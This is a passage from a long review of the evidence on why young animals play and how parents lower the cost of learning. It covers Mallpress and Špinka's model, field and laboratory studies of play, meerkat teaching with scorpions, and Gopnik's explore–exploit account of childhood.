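0.9998 × (0.5 × value with 3 less energy and 1 more ability + 0.5 × value with 3 less energy and the same ability)

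where 0.9998 is the chance of surviving the step and both values refer to the next step. Comparing this with the values of foraging and resting gives the best activity. The full set of best activities is a policy, though the animal does not learn it by trial and error as the predator in the opening example did. Mallpress and Špinka then run a population forward under this policy to see what the animals do at each age.

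### Where play is the best choice

The model comes in three versions, which differ in what ability does. In the first, which suits grazing animals such as gazelles, ability makes foraging safer. The risk of foraging falls steadily from 0.005 per step with no ability to 0.0002 at full ability, which is the same as the risk of play.

78% of animals would survive fifty steps of foraging at a 0.005 risk of death per step (0.995⁵⁰), while 99% would survive fifty steps of play at a risk of 0.0002 (0.9998⁵⁰). This comparison overstates the advantage of play. Foragers become safer as they learn, and allowing for that raises their survival to about 82%. Play also uses energy that the animal must later replace by foraging more.

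A rough calculation for all 200 steps, using average amounts of food, shows how much these corrections matter. An animal that starts with 100 units and never plays needs to forage on about 58 steps to finish with 150, and it can rest on the others. An animal that plays for the first 50 steps must forage on about 98 of the remaining 150 to finish with the same amount. But it starts foraging with about 25 points of ability, so it avoids the most dangerous part of learning. About 81% of the animals that play survive to the end, slightly more than the 79% of those that never play.

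In the full model, animals with moderate energy do best to play while their parents feed them. Those with very little should forage, because a few steps without food could kill them. Those with a lot should rest, since they need little more foraging to reach the target. This last result distinguishes the practice theory from the surplus-energy theory, under which we would expect the best-fed animals to play most. In a population that starts with 100 units each, every animal spends its spare time playing for the first 50 steps. Most then switch to foraging, though some play continues until about step 150. The animals still gain most of their ability by foraging.

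In the second version, which suits predators such as cats, ability raises the chance of catching food from 0.1 to 0.9, while the predation risk of foraging stays at 0.002. Beginners spend 2 units of energy on each hunt and get back 0.5 on average. To break even, they must succeed 40% of the time, which takes about 38 points of ability. Fifty steps of hunting add about 40 points on average, but fifty steps of play add only 25. A cub that only played until its parents stopped feeding it would therefore lose energy when it began to hunt.

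So a cub has less room for play than a young gazelle. About 40% of the animals play at any one time during the first 30 steps, and play falls to zero by weaning. The result is also sensitive to the default values. When Mallpress and Špinka varied them one at a time, play fell below 5% of lifetime choices if it used more than 3 units of energy, if it improved ability less than half the time, or if beginners caught food on more than 10% of attempts. This version comes closest to representing a young predator that has to learn about dangerous prey, but it leaves out injuries from the prey. If skill prevented injuries as well as bringing in more food, play would probably be worthwhile more often.

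In the third version, ability raises the chance of reproducing at maturity from 0.1 to 0.9 and has no effect before then. Mallpress and Špinka first assume that foraging teaches nothing about mating, as may be true of rats, which forage alone. At least 20% of the animals then play at every step, rising to about 60% near maturity. Play remains worthwhile even if it improves ability only once in a hundred steps. Mallpress and Špinka find this result less compelling than their others, since animals will obviously play if they have no other way to improve.

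They then assume that foraging is better social practice than play, as it might be for wolves or dolphins that hunt together. The animals forage first and begin to play at about step 25, when they have enough food and can gain their remaining ability more safely by playing. After about step 150 they rest. This result depends on the assumption that energy above 150 units has no extra value. If larger reserves improve the animal's prospects, play becomes very rare.

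In several mammals, play peaks around weaning and then declines. Of these results, only the one for social hunters resembles that pattern. But the model starts when the young can already forage, so it may leave out the earliest play.

### What the model assumes

Mallpress and Špinka assume that play is safe and improves ability, so their model cannot be evidence for either claim. They acknowledge that modelling the benefits of play "will involve begging the question". The low risk is a substantial assumption. They mention that playing animals may stop watching for danger, as South American fur seals do, and much of the case for play would disappear if it were as dangerous as foraging.

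The model also assumes that whatever an animal learns in one setting carries over fully to another. In the model, an animal gains points of ability more slowly from play than from foraging, but each point is worth just as much. The model therefore leaves out the danger that a cub will learn the wrong lesson from gentle playmates.

The model also includes little exploration. The animal doesn't know whether it will find food on a given step, but it has nothing to learn about which actions are dangerous. Play raises its ability with a fixed probability. Mallpress and Špinka say the activity could equally be deliberate training or getting to know the local landscape. The model therefore supports the value of protected practice in general, but doesn't show whether animals benefit from trying new things.

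The model does, however, answer the objection that real tasks are always the best way to learn. Practice that teaches less and uses more resources can still be worthwhile if it is safe enough. In the first version, play fills at least 5% of lifetime choices only if foraging is at least six times as dangerous as play for a beginner. Biologists could check that ratio in a real species. The model also implies that play that prepares an animal for foraging should come early, while play that prepares it for mating can continue until maturity.

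It is harder to explain why animals play when they could practise more efficiently. The zoologist Caroline Loizos saw "no reason why the animal should not just practise". Mallpress and Špinka, who quote her, can only speculate about the answer. Prey resists and the ground is uneven, so varied movements may prepare an animal better than a perfect routine. Play may also train several abilities at once, such as reaction time and judgement, or lead an animal to solve rare problems that it would never meet in repetitive practice. The model cannot be used to test these suggestions, because it represents ability as a single number and leaves out how varied the practice was.

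## Whether play improves skill and survival

Mallpress and Špinka had to assume that play improves an animal's abilities and that it is safer than the real task. Biologists have tested both assumptions and found mixed evidence that play improves skills. Play is also less safe than it looks, because a playmate's restraint does not protect an animal from predators or disease.

### Kittens and meerkats

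If play is practice, animals that play more should become more skilled. The biologist Tim Caro tested this in 1980 by raising some kittens with toys and others without. As adults, the two groups were equally successful hunters. But a kitten without toys can still stalk a sibling, so the experiment removed only one kind of play. Cats also learn by hunting real prey, and that practice could have erased an early advantage by adulthood, even if the advantage would have mattered a great deal to a newly weaned kitten in the wild.

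Lynda Sharpe looked for benefits of play in wild meerkats, small African mongooses. Their close-knit groups make them a good test of whether play helps animals form bonds or avoid quarrels. In the thesis *Play and social relationships in the meerkat*, Sharpe reported no such effect. Playmates were no less aggressive to each other than other pairs. Meerkats that played more did not stay longer in their group or do more of its shared work. Young meerkats often leave home with a partner, but they had not played more with that partner than with comparable animals they left behind. Experience of play fighting did not make them better fighters either.

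Every young meerkat plays, so Sharpe could only compare those that played more with those that played less. She recalled in the magazine *Natural History* that nobody could stop a meerkat from playing just to see what happened. Such a comparison will miss any benefit from the first few hours of play, because all the animals get it.

It can also miss a benefit that is small but important. Suppose play raised the chance of surviving to adulthood from 50% to 55%, an advantage that natural selection would strongly favour. A standard formula gives the number of animals needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two survival rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

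*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 animals per group. With 36 per group, which is more typical of field studies of play, the difference would have to be about 30 percentage points. The meerkat results are therefore strong evidence against large benefits but only weak evidence against small ones.

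Results on fighting also differ between species. Pellis, Pellis and Himmler (2014), in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, contrast the meerkats with yellow-bellied marmots, in which play in youth predicts later dominance. But the marmot result is about which animals won their play fights. A strong young marmot may win both in play and as an adult without having learned anything from playing.

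An earlier experiment found that female domestic pigs that had played more before weaning won more contests later, while males that had played more won fewer. In *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020) tested whether play teaches pigs to judge a fight. They analysed 38 staged contests between unfamiliar eight-week-old pigs, half between two frequent players and half between two infrequent ones. They expected the frequent players to assess their opponents, but these pigs seemed to fight until they reached a limit set by their own strength. The infrequent players' behaviour fitted neither pattern. Weller and colleagues suggest that play may teach a pig how strong it is. However, the pigs chose how much to play, and the researchers proposed this explanation after their original prediction had failed.

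*Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* found a similarly inconsistent benefit in pigs. Pigs that received play attacks from many partners had fewer skin wounds after a staged contest, but most other measures of a pig's place in the play network did not predict wounds.

### Healthy animals play more

A link between play and survival doesn't show that play helps animals survive, because food can affect both. Suppose 80 of 100 well-fed cubs survive, but only 40 of 100 hungry cubs do. If the well-fed cubs play a lot and the hungry ones hardly play, playful cubs will survive twice as often as unplayful ones, even if play does nothing for them. To test whether play itself helps, a biologist must compare cubs in equally good condition or experimentally change how much they play.

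When researchers gave some wild meerkats extra food, those animals played more than twice as often as meerkats without it. Both the extra energy and the time saved on foraging contributed to the increase.

The best-known evidence that play helps animals survive comes from Robert and Johanna Fagen, who studied brown bear cubs on Admiralty Island in Alaska, in what the National Institute for Play describes as a ten-year field study. In 2004 the Fagens reported that cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to be alive the following summer. Play still predicted survival after they allowed for the cubs' condition, the supply of salmon and differences between mothers. In 2009 they reported a link between play and survival over several years.

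This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but the cubs came from a small number of families in one place. Statistical correction is also only as good as the measurements behind it. A cub with an early infection might already be playing less but still look healthy to an observer with binoculars. Even if play did keep the cubs alive, they may not have learned anything from it. *Juvenile social play predicts docility in Belding's ground squirrels* (Hurst-Hopf, Monroy Montemayor and colleagues, 2023) mentions the possibility that play helped the cubs by relieving stress.

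Belding's ground squirrels are easier to study because the young do nearly all their playing in their first two weeks above ground, so biologists can test them before and after. Scott Nunes and colleagues did this in *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels* (2004). Squirrels that played more improved more in tests of motor skill, and those with many playmates finished with better skills than those with few. The squirrels also climbed larger boxes over the weeks, which suggests that they kept choosing harder tasks as their skills improved.

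Heavier squirrels played more, so good condition could account for some of the link between play and skill. It could also help explain Nunes's later finding that females that had played more in youth were more likely to raise a litter as yearlings. Hurst-Hopf and colleagues studied how 90 juvenile squirrels reacted to being held, allowing for the juveniles' weight, their growth and how docile their mothers were. Over two weeks, the squirrels all tended to struggle more, and the change was greater in those that played more. Struggling more may help a squirrel in a predator's grip, but nobody has shown that it does.

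In *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) found that wild Assamese macaque infants that spent more time in vigorous play acquired motor skills faster but grew more slowly. If the playful infants had learned faster only because they were in better condition, they should also have grown faster. Their slower growth suggests that they used energy for play that they could have used to grow.

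Food supply still makes the link between play and motor skill harder to interpret. *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*, a later study of the same macaques, reports that when less food was available, infants grew less, played less and acquired motor skills more slowly. But they still played in lean seasons, and Pod Academy's *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, a commentary on the 2015 study, interprets this as a sign that developing skills takes priority over growth. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with infants playing more because they are already well coordinated.

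### Interrupting play in the wild

An experiment could rule out both good condition and natural ability as explanations. Sharpe thought such an experiment impossible in meerkats, but Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024) reported one in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*. They randomly assigned 21 litters to three groups. In one group, an observer walked towards the young squirrels whenever they began to play and kept going until they stopped. In another, the observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. Observers left the third group alone, apart from ordinary observation and testing.

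The interruptions made squirrels in the first group play less often and for shorter periods than those in the other two, although all three groups had played equally when undisturbed. To measure caution, Ryan and colleagues had a person walk towards a lone squirrel and record the distances at which it noticed the person and fled. They tested each squirrel when it first came above ground and again near the end of the play period.

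The final sample was 115 squirrels. All three groups became more cautious with age, fleeing when the person was farther away. This increase in flight distance was significantly smaller in the squirrels whose play had been interrupted. The distance at which they noticed the person also increased less, but that difference was not statistically significant. Squirrels disturbed only when they weren't playing did not differ from undisturbed ones.

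Ryan and colleagues conclude that play promotes caution, which would be useful to a small prey animal. But the caution test closely resembled the method used to stop play. In both, a person walked towards squirrels at one metre per second, so the squirrels whose play was stopped may have learned that an approaching human is harmless. The group disturbed at other times does not rule this out, because the observer walked through its area on a schedule and did not head straight for particular squirrels. Ryan and colleagues also acknowledge that those disturbances were fairly infrequent and mild.

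The experiment also can't show whether losing play made the squirrels more likely to die, because far too few disappeared. In the first two weeks, three disappeared from the undisturbed group, two from the group disturbed at other times and three from the group whose play was interrupted.

### Rats raised without play

Researchers can run more tightly controlled experiments with laboratory rats. Rats play most between about three and six weeks of age, and researchers usually prevent play by housing each rat alone for those weeks, then returning it to company. But a rat living alone loses much more than play, because it also has no one to huddle with, groom or follow. Isolation can impair learning in other species too. In *Social Housing Improves Dairy Calves' Performance in Two Cognitive Tests*, calves housed alone made more errors than calves housed in pairs when the experimenters reversed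 a rule the calves had learned.

This kind of test, called *reversal learning*, is a common measure of flexibility. A rat might learn that pressing the left of two levers brings food, and then the experimenter switches the food to the right lever. In the probabilistic version, both levers bring food only some of the time, one more often than the other. When a press brings no food, the rat has to judge whether it was unlucky or whether the better lever has changed.

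St John Wallis and colleagues review an experiment that used this version of the test on adult rats that had been alone at the age when rats play. They emphasise that the deprived rats used a simpler strategy, tending to repeat a choice where normal rats would respond to its outcome, and they take this as a sign of poorer flexibility. But the deprived rats completed more reversals than the controls, so they did better by the crudest measure. Sticking with a lever after one failure is often sensible when failures can be due to chance. The experiment shows that early experience changed how the rats decided, but it is less clear that the change was for the worse.

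The experimenters also recorded electrical currents in slices of the adult rats' medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps control other circuits and hold back inappropriate actions. Currents from inhibitory connections, which quieten other cells, were weaker in the deprived rats, while those from excitatory connections were unchanged. The deprived rats also had fewer inhibitory connections of one type. A follow-up, *Social play behavior shapes the development of prefrontal inhibition* (Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga, 2023), found that the effects differ between parts of the prefrontal cortex and appear at different times.

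The original experiment included rats that lived alone but had one hour of social play each day, to separate the effect of play from that of company. Their behaviour in the lever test partly returned to normal. These rats still spent 23 hours a day alone, so isolation by itself is unlikely to explain the whole change in strategy. But the hour of play also gave them company, and a stricter test would give other rats an hour with a partner and no chance to play. The inhibitory currents did not recover at all. St John Wallis and colleagues suggest that either isolation caused this change or an hour of play was too little to prevent it. In either case, the weaker inhibition cannot be the only reason the deprived rats behaved differently.

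*Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (2023) also separated the effects of play from those of company, by comparing isolated rats with rats that had company but could not play because of a barrier. Males from both groups mounted females less often as adults, after as little as two weeks without play. Since the males behind the barrier had company, the researchers attribute the effect to the lack of play, though the barrier also prevented ordinary touching. Females showed almost no lasting effects across a wide range of tests, which counts against the idea that play is equally necessary for all young rats.

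Another solution is to house young rats with adults, which do not play with them. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes how Bell and colleagues compared rats housed this way with young rats housed together. Studies of this kind suggest that play helps prune the branches of nerve cells in frontal areas of the brain. Pruning is a normal part of development, but a change in the shape of brain cells does not by itself show that behaviour has improved.

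*Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* (2024) found only modest effects from keeping young rats apart for the same three weeks. Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the importance of play. In a cage with nothing to climb, catch or flee from, a playmate may be nearly the only source of surprise, whereas a wild rat has many others. The kind of play may matter as well as the amount. *Opportunities for risk-taking during play alters cognitive performance and prefrontal inhibitory signalling* (Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues, 2024) found that giving rats chances to take risks during play changed both their later performance and their prefrontal inhibition.

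These experiments are the best evidence that being deprived of play has lasting effects. They fit the idea that play trains animals for the unexpected better than they fit Groos's account of play as practice, since choosing between levers has little in common with wrestling. But a lever that stops giving a reward is a mild surprise, and these tests did not measure how well animals recover from a fall or a fright.

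### Babies and pretend play

Children learning to walk can fall thousands of times because the falls are nearly harmless. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* recorded children aged 12 to 19 months during free play and found that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. If each fall carried a 1% risk of death, half of the children would be dead after about four hours. The children fell less as they gained walking experience, but they were also growing older and stronger, so the recordings can't show how much of the improvement came from practice.

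Stahl and Feigenson's 2015 experiments, mentioned earlier, also measured learning. The 110 babies watched either an event that seemed to break the laws of physics or a nearly identical ordinary one. An experimenter then taught some of them that the toy made a particular sound, and those who had seen the surprising event learned this better. Babies also explored the toy more if it had surprised them, when they were given the chance to handle it.

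These results fit the information-seeking account, but the measured learning came from an adult's demonstration, so they do not show how much the babies learned by banging and dropping the toys. They also do not show that babies who explore more gain a lasting advantage.

In 2013, a review by Angeline Lillard and colleagues found little evidence that pretend play improves language, social skills or executive function (the abilities people use to plan and control their actions), although many psychologists had assumed that its benefits were well established. Many of the studies were correlational, and in some of the experiments the person testing the children knew which of them had been encouraged to pretend. Lillard and colleagues distinguished three possibilities: pretend play may be essential to a particular ability, it may be one of several ways to acquire it, or it may accompany something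 else that produces the ability, such as attention from an adult.

Later experiments are more encouraging. St John Wallis and colleagues cite an eight-week programme of pretend play and a seven-week programme of role play, both of which improved children's ability to switch between tasks or rules. They also cite a study in which a single nine-minute session of physical play had a similar effect. Nine minutes of play is unlikely to have permanently changed the children's abilities, and the exercise may simply have made them more alert. The longer programmes are more relevant to development, but when adults took part, the effect of their help is difficult to separate from that of the play.

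Evidence from everyday life is weaker still. St John Wallis and colleagues describe a study in which children whose parents thought play was important switched tasks more easily in Hungary but not in Ethiopia. Parents who value play may differ from other parents in many other ways, and those differences may not be the same in the two countries.

### How dangerous play is

Play fighting seldom causes serious injury, but predators can attack animals while they play. Robert Harcourt documented this danger in 1991 in a colony of South American fur seals in Peru, where southern sea lions preyed on the pups. Of the 26 pups he knew the sea lions had killed, 22 had been playing when they were attacked.

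How dangerous play was compared with other activities depends on how much of their time the pups spent playing. Twenty-two pups died during play and four at other times. Even if the pups had played half the time, an hour of play would have been five and a half times as dangerous as an hour of anything else. If they had played a fifth of the time, it would have been 22 times as dangerous. Some of this danger probably came from where they played, since sea lions can reach pups in shallow water but not those asleep farther up the beach.

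The fur seal deaths show that the assumption of safe play in Mallpress and Špinka's model can be badly wrong. They do not refute the model, because pups live on milk and would mostly rest rather than forage if they did not play. For play to benefit these pups overall, its gains must outweigh a substantial risk of death.

Play can also spread disease. In *The Price of Play*, Kuehl, Elzner and colleagues (2008) analysed long-term records of two chimpanzee communities in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, where respiratory infections kill many infants. Infant deaths rose and fell in regular cycles that environmental changes did not explain well. Kuehl and colleagues propose that the cycles sustain themselves. When an outbreak kills several infants, their mothers become fertile again at about the same time and give birth close together about a year later. When the new infants reach the age at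 which chimpanzees play most, they are in frequent contact, so the next infection spreads easily among them.

The researchers inferred the role of play from the timing, which fits, but they did not trace infections between playmates. Young chimpanzees of the same age also share other contacts, but play is the main way they come into contact with each other, so it is a plausible route of infection. A young animal also can't learn to avoid this danger by playing, because wrestling with a partner doesn't reveal whether the partner is infectious.

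The macaques' slower growth is a less dramatic harm, but it could affect more animals. A smaller adult may be weaker in a fight or start to breed later. According to Pod Academy's commentary, young males played more than females and grew more slowly, especially while practising movements used in fighting. They may have given up some size to gain skill, though a male needs both to defeat a rival.

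The evolution of rodents also suggests that play has drawbacks. Pellis and colleagues mapped the complexity of play fighting onto a family tree of mice, rats and their relatives. The common ancestor probably had moderately complex play. Some of its descendants play in more complex ways, while others have simpler play or almost none. They argue that natural selection removes play where its benefits are too small to outweigh its drawbacks. If so, no benefit of play can be essential to rodents in general, and other species manage without whatever rats gain from it.

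### What would settle the question

The evidence best supports modest, general benefits, such as better coordination in squirrels and macaques and changes in how rats make decisions. There is little evidence that young animals play at hunting or fighting because it makes them much better at either. Sharpe's results are evidence against the idea that play strengthens social bonds in meerkats, but they don't rule this out in other species. The surplus resource model correctly predicts that well-fed animals play more, but it doesn't easily explain macaques that keep playing when food is scarce, even though this slows their growth.

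Researchers could strengthen the ground squirrel experiment by interrupting play in some litters and, each time, interrupting a matched litter that was not playing. Both groups would then have the same number and kind of interruptions. The signal used to interrupt them should be unlike anything in the later tests, so that getting used to it could not affect the results. Giving extra food to half of the litters in each group would separate the effects of play from those of good physical condition.

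Testers who did not know which squirrels had been deprived of play would then measure several abilities for which the theories lead to different predictions. If Groos was right, the deprived squirrels should be worse at the movements they would have practised in play, such as chasing and grappling. If play is training for the unexpected, they should do worse when a perch suddenly tips or a model hawk appears, even if they chase just as well as the others. If play is mainly a source of new behaviour, they should be worse at opening an unfamiliar feeder. If both groups did equally well on all these tests, the results would favour the explanations that involve no learning.

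An effect on survival would take much longer to detect. The population that Ryan and colleagues studied produces 25 to 40 litters a year, and the litters in their experiment had five to seven young. Detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 55% would take about 3,120 squirrels, split between two groups, which would mean studying every litter in the meadow for 11 to 25 years. Because littermates resemble one another, the number of squirrels needed would be even higher.

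Even this experiment would not show whether animals need to *play* or only to practise somewhere safe. Captive rats would be more suitable for testing that. Some could wrestle with a partner for an hour a day, while others spent that hour with a partner that does not play, working for food on an obstacle course that kept changing. If both groups recovered equally well from later surprises, varied practice in safety would be enough, and play would be one way of getting it. If the wrestling rats recovered better, play would have to offer something the course lacked, such as an opponent that adapts or the freedom to choose the next difficulty.

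## How parents lower the cost of mistakes

A playmate can make wrestling safer by holding back, but parents and other adults can do more. They can feed young animals that are still clumsy, guard them from predators such as sea lions, restrict where they go, make tasks easier, and reward or correct what they try.

When adults feed their young, the young can fail to catch food without starving. Adult meerkats feed pups from about 30 days of age, when the pups begin to follow the group, until they can feed themselves at about 90 days, according to *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates*. Until then, a pup can let a beetle escape and still eat. Humans feed their young for much longer. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of about seven,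 while children in foraging societies take at least 15 years.

Feeding the young does not protect them from predators, so adults also stand guard or keep them out of dangerous places. But young animals kept away from a place learn nothing about it. Pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, avoid this problem by guiding their young with a call. Adults give a "purr" call when they feed their nestlings, and later use it to lead fledglings to food or away from danger. Nestlings normally start responding to the call at 13 days old. When researchers played it during feeds on days 9 to 11, nestlings responded by day 11, but playing it between feeds had no such effect. So the young learn the call in the nest, where a mistake does no harm, and can later follow it away from a predator they know nothing about.

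Some adults seem to push the young into danger. Macaque mothers sometimes break contact with an infant and then signal to it to come back, which may teach it to move about on its own. Infants whose mothers often did this developed motor skills faster, though the mothers may have been responding to infants that were already more able. But other members of the group may kidnap an infant that is out of its mother's reach, and some kidnapped infants have died of thirst or hunger. Killer whales strand themselves on beaches to catch seals, and adults may teach their calves to do the same. Observers have found calves stuck on land and at risk of dying.

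### Shaping

Psychologists have studied rewarding and correcting attempts more closely than any other kind of help. B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck a particular spot on a wall. An untrained pigeon might never peck the spot by chance, so a trainer who waited for the finished behaviour might have nothing to reward. Skinner therefore gave food first when the bird turned towards the spot, then only when it moved closer, and finally only when its beak touched the spot. This method, called shaping, leads a learner to a behaviour through successive, easier approximations that someone else chooses.

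Shaping solves the problem of success being too rare to learn from, but it makes learning safer only if the early approximations are themselves safe. If a trainer shaped a cub's attack on a porcupine by rewarding each step closer, the cub would still get quills in its face.

Skinner's method also requires the trainer to watch what the learner does, withhold the reward for poor attempts and raise the standard as the learner improves. Few animal parents clearly do all this. Hens come fairly close. They peck at the ground and call to draw chicks to good food, and call more intensely when the chicks eat something unpalatable. But Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, say there is only weak evidence that this helps chicks learn to forage better.

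The biologists Tim Caro and Marc Hauser called teaching by encouragement or punishment *coaching*. They contrasted it with *opportunity teaching*, in which an adult puts the young in a situation where they can learn. The best evidence from predators concerns opportunity teaching. The adult makes the prey easier to handle, and a youngster that handles it well gets to eat it as a reward. This fits the broad meaning of shaping, since the adult sets a series of easier tasks, but the adult doesn't have to judge and reward each attempt.

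### How meerkats learn to handle scorpions

Scorpions are nutritious, but according to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, a sting can kill a meerkat that handles one badly. Pups need practice that they cannot get by watching, and they very rarely find such prey themselves. Thornton and McAuliffe (2006) showed in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* how parents and other older group members, known as helpers, provide this practice.

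A meerkat hunting for itself eats its catch at once. When the group has young pups, it typically kills or disables moving prey before carrying it to a begging pup, and it often removes a scorpion's sting. As the pups grow older, the adults bring them more of their prey intact. This is graduated exposure, in which a learner meets more danger or difficulty as it becomes more able.

The progression from dead to disabled to intact scorpions is only approximate. Susan Milius reported in *Science News* that Thornton and McAuliffe recorded adults giving pups prey more than 2,000 times. Even the youngest pups received 65% of this prey alive, and the oldest almost 90%. These percentages cover lizards and other animals as well as scorpions, and live prey may still be disabled. Helpers are more likely to kill the large-clawed *Opistophthalmus*, which pinches beginners painfully, than *Parabuthus*, which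 is considerably more venomous but less aggressive. Whether they kill a scorpion first therefore seems to depend more on how hard it is to handle than on how venomous it is. They remove the sting about equally often from both kinds.

Meerkat helpers respond to a pup's begging calls, which change with age, so they do not need to know how skilled the pup is. When Thornton and McAuliffe played recordings of older pups to groups with young pups, the adults began to bring live prey that the pups were too young to handle. When they played the calls of young pups to groups with older ones, the adults killed more of the prey.

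This cue works because a pup's voice, age and skill normally change together. If a pup were slow to learn for its age, helpers responding to its calls would presumably still bring it prey that was too difficult. Helpers partly correct for such mismatches by watching the pup after they give it prey. According to the University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young*, they nudge prey towards a reluctant pup and retrieve prey that escapes, sometimes disabling it further before giving it back.

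To test whether practice with live prey helps, Thornton and McAuliffe gave some meerkat pups four live, stingless scorpions a day for three days, while littermates received dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg. Afterwards, all the pups given live scorpions subdued a new one, whereas two-thirds of those given egg let it escape. The pups given live scorpions also did better than those given dead ones, which suggests that they had learned more than to recognise scorpions as food.

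The experiment shows that safe practice speeds up learning, but not how many pups it saves or whether helpers introduce prey in the best order. To find out, researchers would have to give unprepared pups scorpions that could sting.

### When help counts as teaching

In 1992, Caro and Hauser defined animal teaching without reference to the teacher's intentions. An adult teaches if it changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive learner, if it loses something by doing so or at least gains no immediate benefit, and if this helps the learner acquire knowledge or skill sooner or better. Meerkat helpers meet all three conditions. They treat prey differently when pups are present, they spend time watching the pups and may lose the prey, and the feeding experiment shows that the pups benefit.

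Ordinary feeding can appear to meet the same conditions, because it takes effort and young animals may come to prefer what their parents bring. Hoppitt and colleagues therefore also require that the adult's behaviour evolved at least partly to promote learning. Meerkats meet this requirement too. If helpers were only saving themselves the trouble of killing prey, they would give live animals only to pups able to deal with them.

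Cats and cheetahs also bring dead, disabled or live prey to their young, depending on the young animals' age. Hoppitt and colleagues rated the evidence for each part of the definition as follows.

| Species | Adult changes its behaviour | Cost to the adult | Young learn sooner or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meerkat | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Cheetah | Strong | Strong | Likely but unproven |
| Domestic cat | Strong | Likely but unproven | Strong |

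Caro found no effect of playing with toys on how well kittens later hunted, but found that kittens that met live prey with their mother present became better hunters than kittens that met prey alone. The mother seems to matter more than the toys, although it is hard to separate the effect of anything she did with the prey from the calming effect of her presence.

If a cheetah cub loses a gazelle, its family may not eat again for several days, while a meerkat that loses one scorpion can find hundreds of other small animals in a day. Hungrier cheetah mothers are less likely to release live prey for their cubs. The National Wildlife Federation's *Educating Cheetah* gives Caro's calculation that cubs also spoil just over 16% of their mother's hunts, for example by playing while the gazelles are looking. But a mother would lose these hunts even if she never taught her cubs anything, because they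 would still be with her.

Caro found little improvement in wild cheetah cubs' hunting over the ten months after they first met live prey. The National Wildlife Federation's *Do Animals Teach?* reports that he was unwilling to call cheetah mothers teachers under his own definition. Cubs also grow stronger over those months, so even a clear improvement would not have proved that practice with live prey caused it.

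Teaching of this kind should be most common where the young need practice that they can't get safely without help, as in predators that hunt alone. By contrast, young wolves can gain experience by joining a pack's hunts beside skilled adults, and young apes spend years watching their elders forage. When predators do teach, the parent bears some of the losses from the youngster's mistakes, so how much practice the youngster gets depends on how much loss the parent can tolerate.

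### Gopnik's account of childhood

Parents who take on these burdens may also free the young to learn differently from adults. Gopnik begins with the choice between exploring and exploiting, which the predator in the opening example also faced. Exploring first and exploiting later usually makes sense, because a beginner has more to learn and more time left to use what it learns.

A method called *simulated annealing* follows the same order when a computer searches a large set of possible solutions. A search that accepts only small improvements can get stuck, like a walker who always goes uphill and stops on a low hill when there is a much higher one across the valley. Simulated annealing starts with large, partly random jumps and gradually makes them smaller. The early jumps make the search more likely to reach the highest hill, and the later, smaller steps take it to the top.

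Gopnik argues that people explore in large jumps during childhood. Children are noisy, impulsive and bad at planning, which would be dangerous in an adult who had to find food. Carers make these traits less dangerous, and Gopnik thinks the traits help children consider possibilities that adults overlook. Exploration and exploitation can also be split between individuals, as in honeybees, whose scouts look for flowers that other workers then visit. But when the same individual explores as a child and exploits as an adult, nobody can benefit from exploration without having explored.

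Across many birds, mammals and insects, species with a longer youth and more parental care tend to have relatively larger brains and rely more on learning. Chickens, by contrast, are competent soon after hatching and mature fast. This pattern fits Gopnik's account, but it also fits others she mentions. Large brains may take longer to grow, or the young may need the time to learn established skills from their elders.

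The more direct evidence comes from experiments in which young children do better than adults. In one, participants watched a box that lit up and played music when an experimenter put certain blocks on it. Some saw that single blocks worked, and others saw that only a combination did. Both groups then saw an ambiguous pattern with new blocks and had to make the box work. Children and adults did equally well when single blocks were the answer, but children were much better at working out that a combination was needed. Gopnik and colleagues found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru and low-income children in the American preschool programme Head Start.

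In another experiment, on people's motives, participants might see both Mary and Josie play on a trampoline and avoid a diving board, which suggests that the situation explains what they do. Preschoolers gave that explanation when it fitted best, while six-year-olds and adults tended to explain the girls' behaviour by their personalities. But teenagers were as flexible as preschoolers in explaining people's behaviour, even though they were much less likely than younger children to work out the unusual rule for the box.

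A third experiment included losses. Participants decided whether to put each block on a machine, knowing that some blocks would earn a reward and others would cause a loss. Black striped blocks caused a loss, but black spotted and white striped ones earned a reward. After a single loss, adults assumed a simpler rule, such as "all black blocks are bad". They stopped using those blocks, so they never saw a black spotted one earn a reward. Preschoolers kept trying every kind of block and learned the real rule.

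Whether the adults were wrong to be cautious depends on how bad a loss is. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of block, three that earn a point and one that loses a point. Someone who avoids all black blocks gains two points for every four blocks. A child who tries everything also gains two, by winning three and losing one, and can gain three once it learns which kind to avoid. But if a second bad block were fatal, the adults' approach would be much better. The children's approach works better only because the losses are small, and in everyday life carers make many of a child's losses small.

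These experiments do not show that protection makes children explore. Adults have seen many more machines and people, so they have better reason to expect the usual explanation, but the tasks in which children did better had unusual answers. A learner with weaker expectations will do well in such tasks even if it is no more inclined to explore. Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better than children in laboratory tasks and are better at making useful new tools. A better test would change how safe the same children felt and measure whether they explored more.

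### Rat pups and their mothers

An experiment on rats seems to test this. According to Gopnik, young rats will approach a cue that leads to a shock, especially when their mother is present. She interprets this as exploration of something unpleasant but informative.

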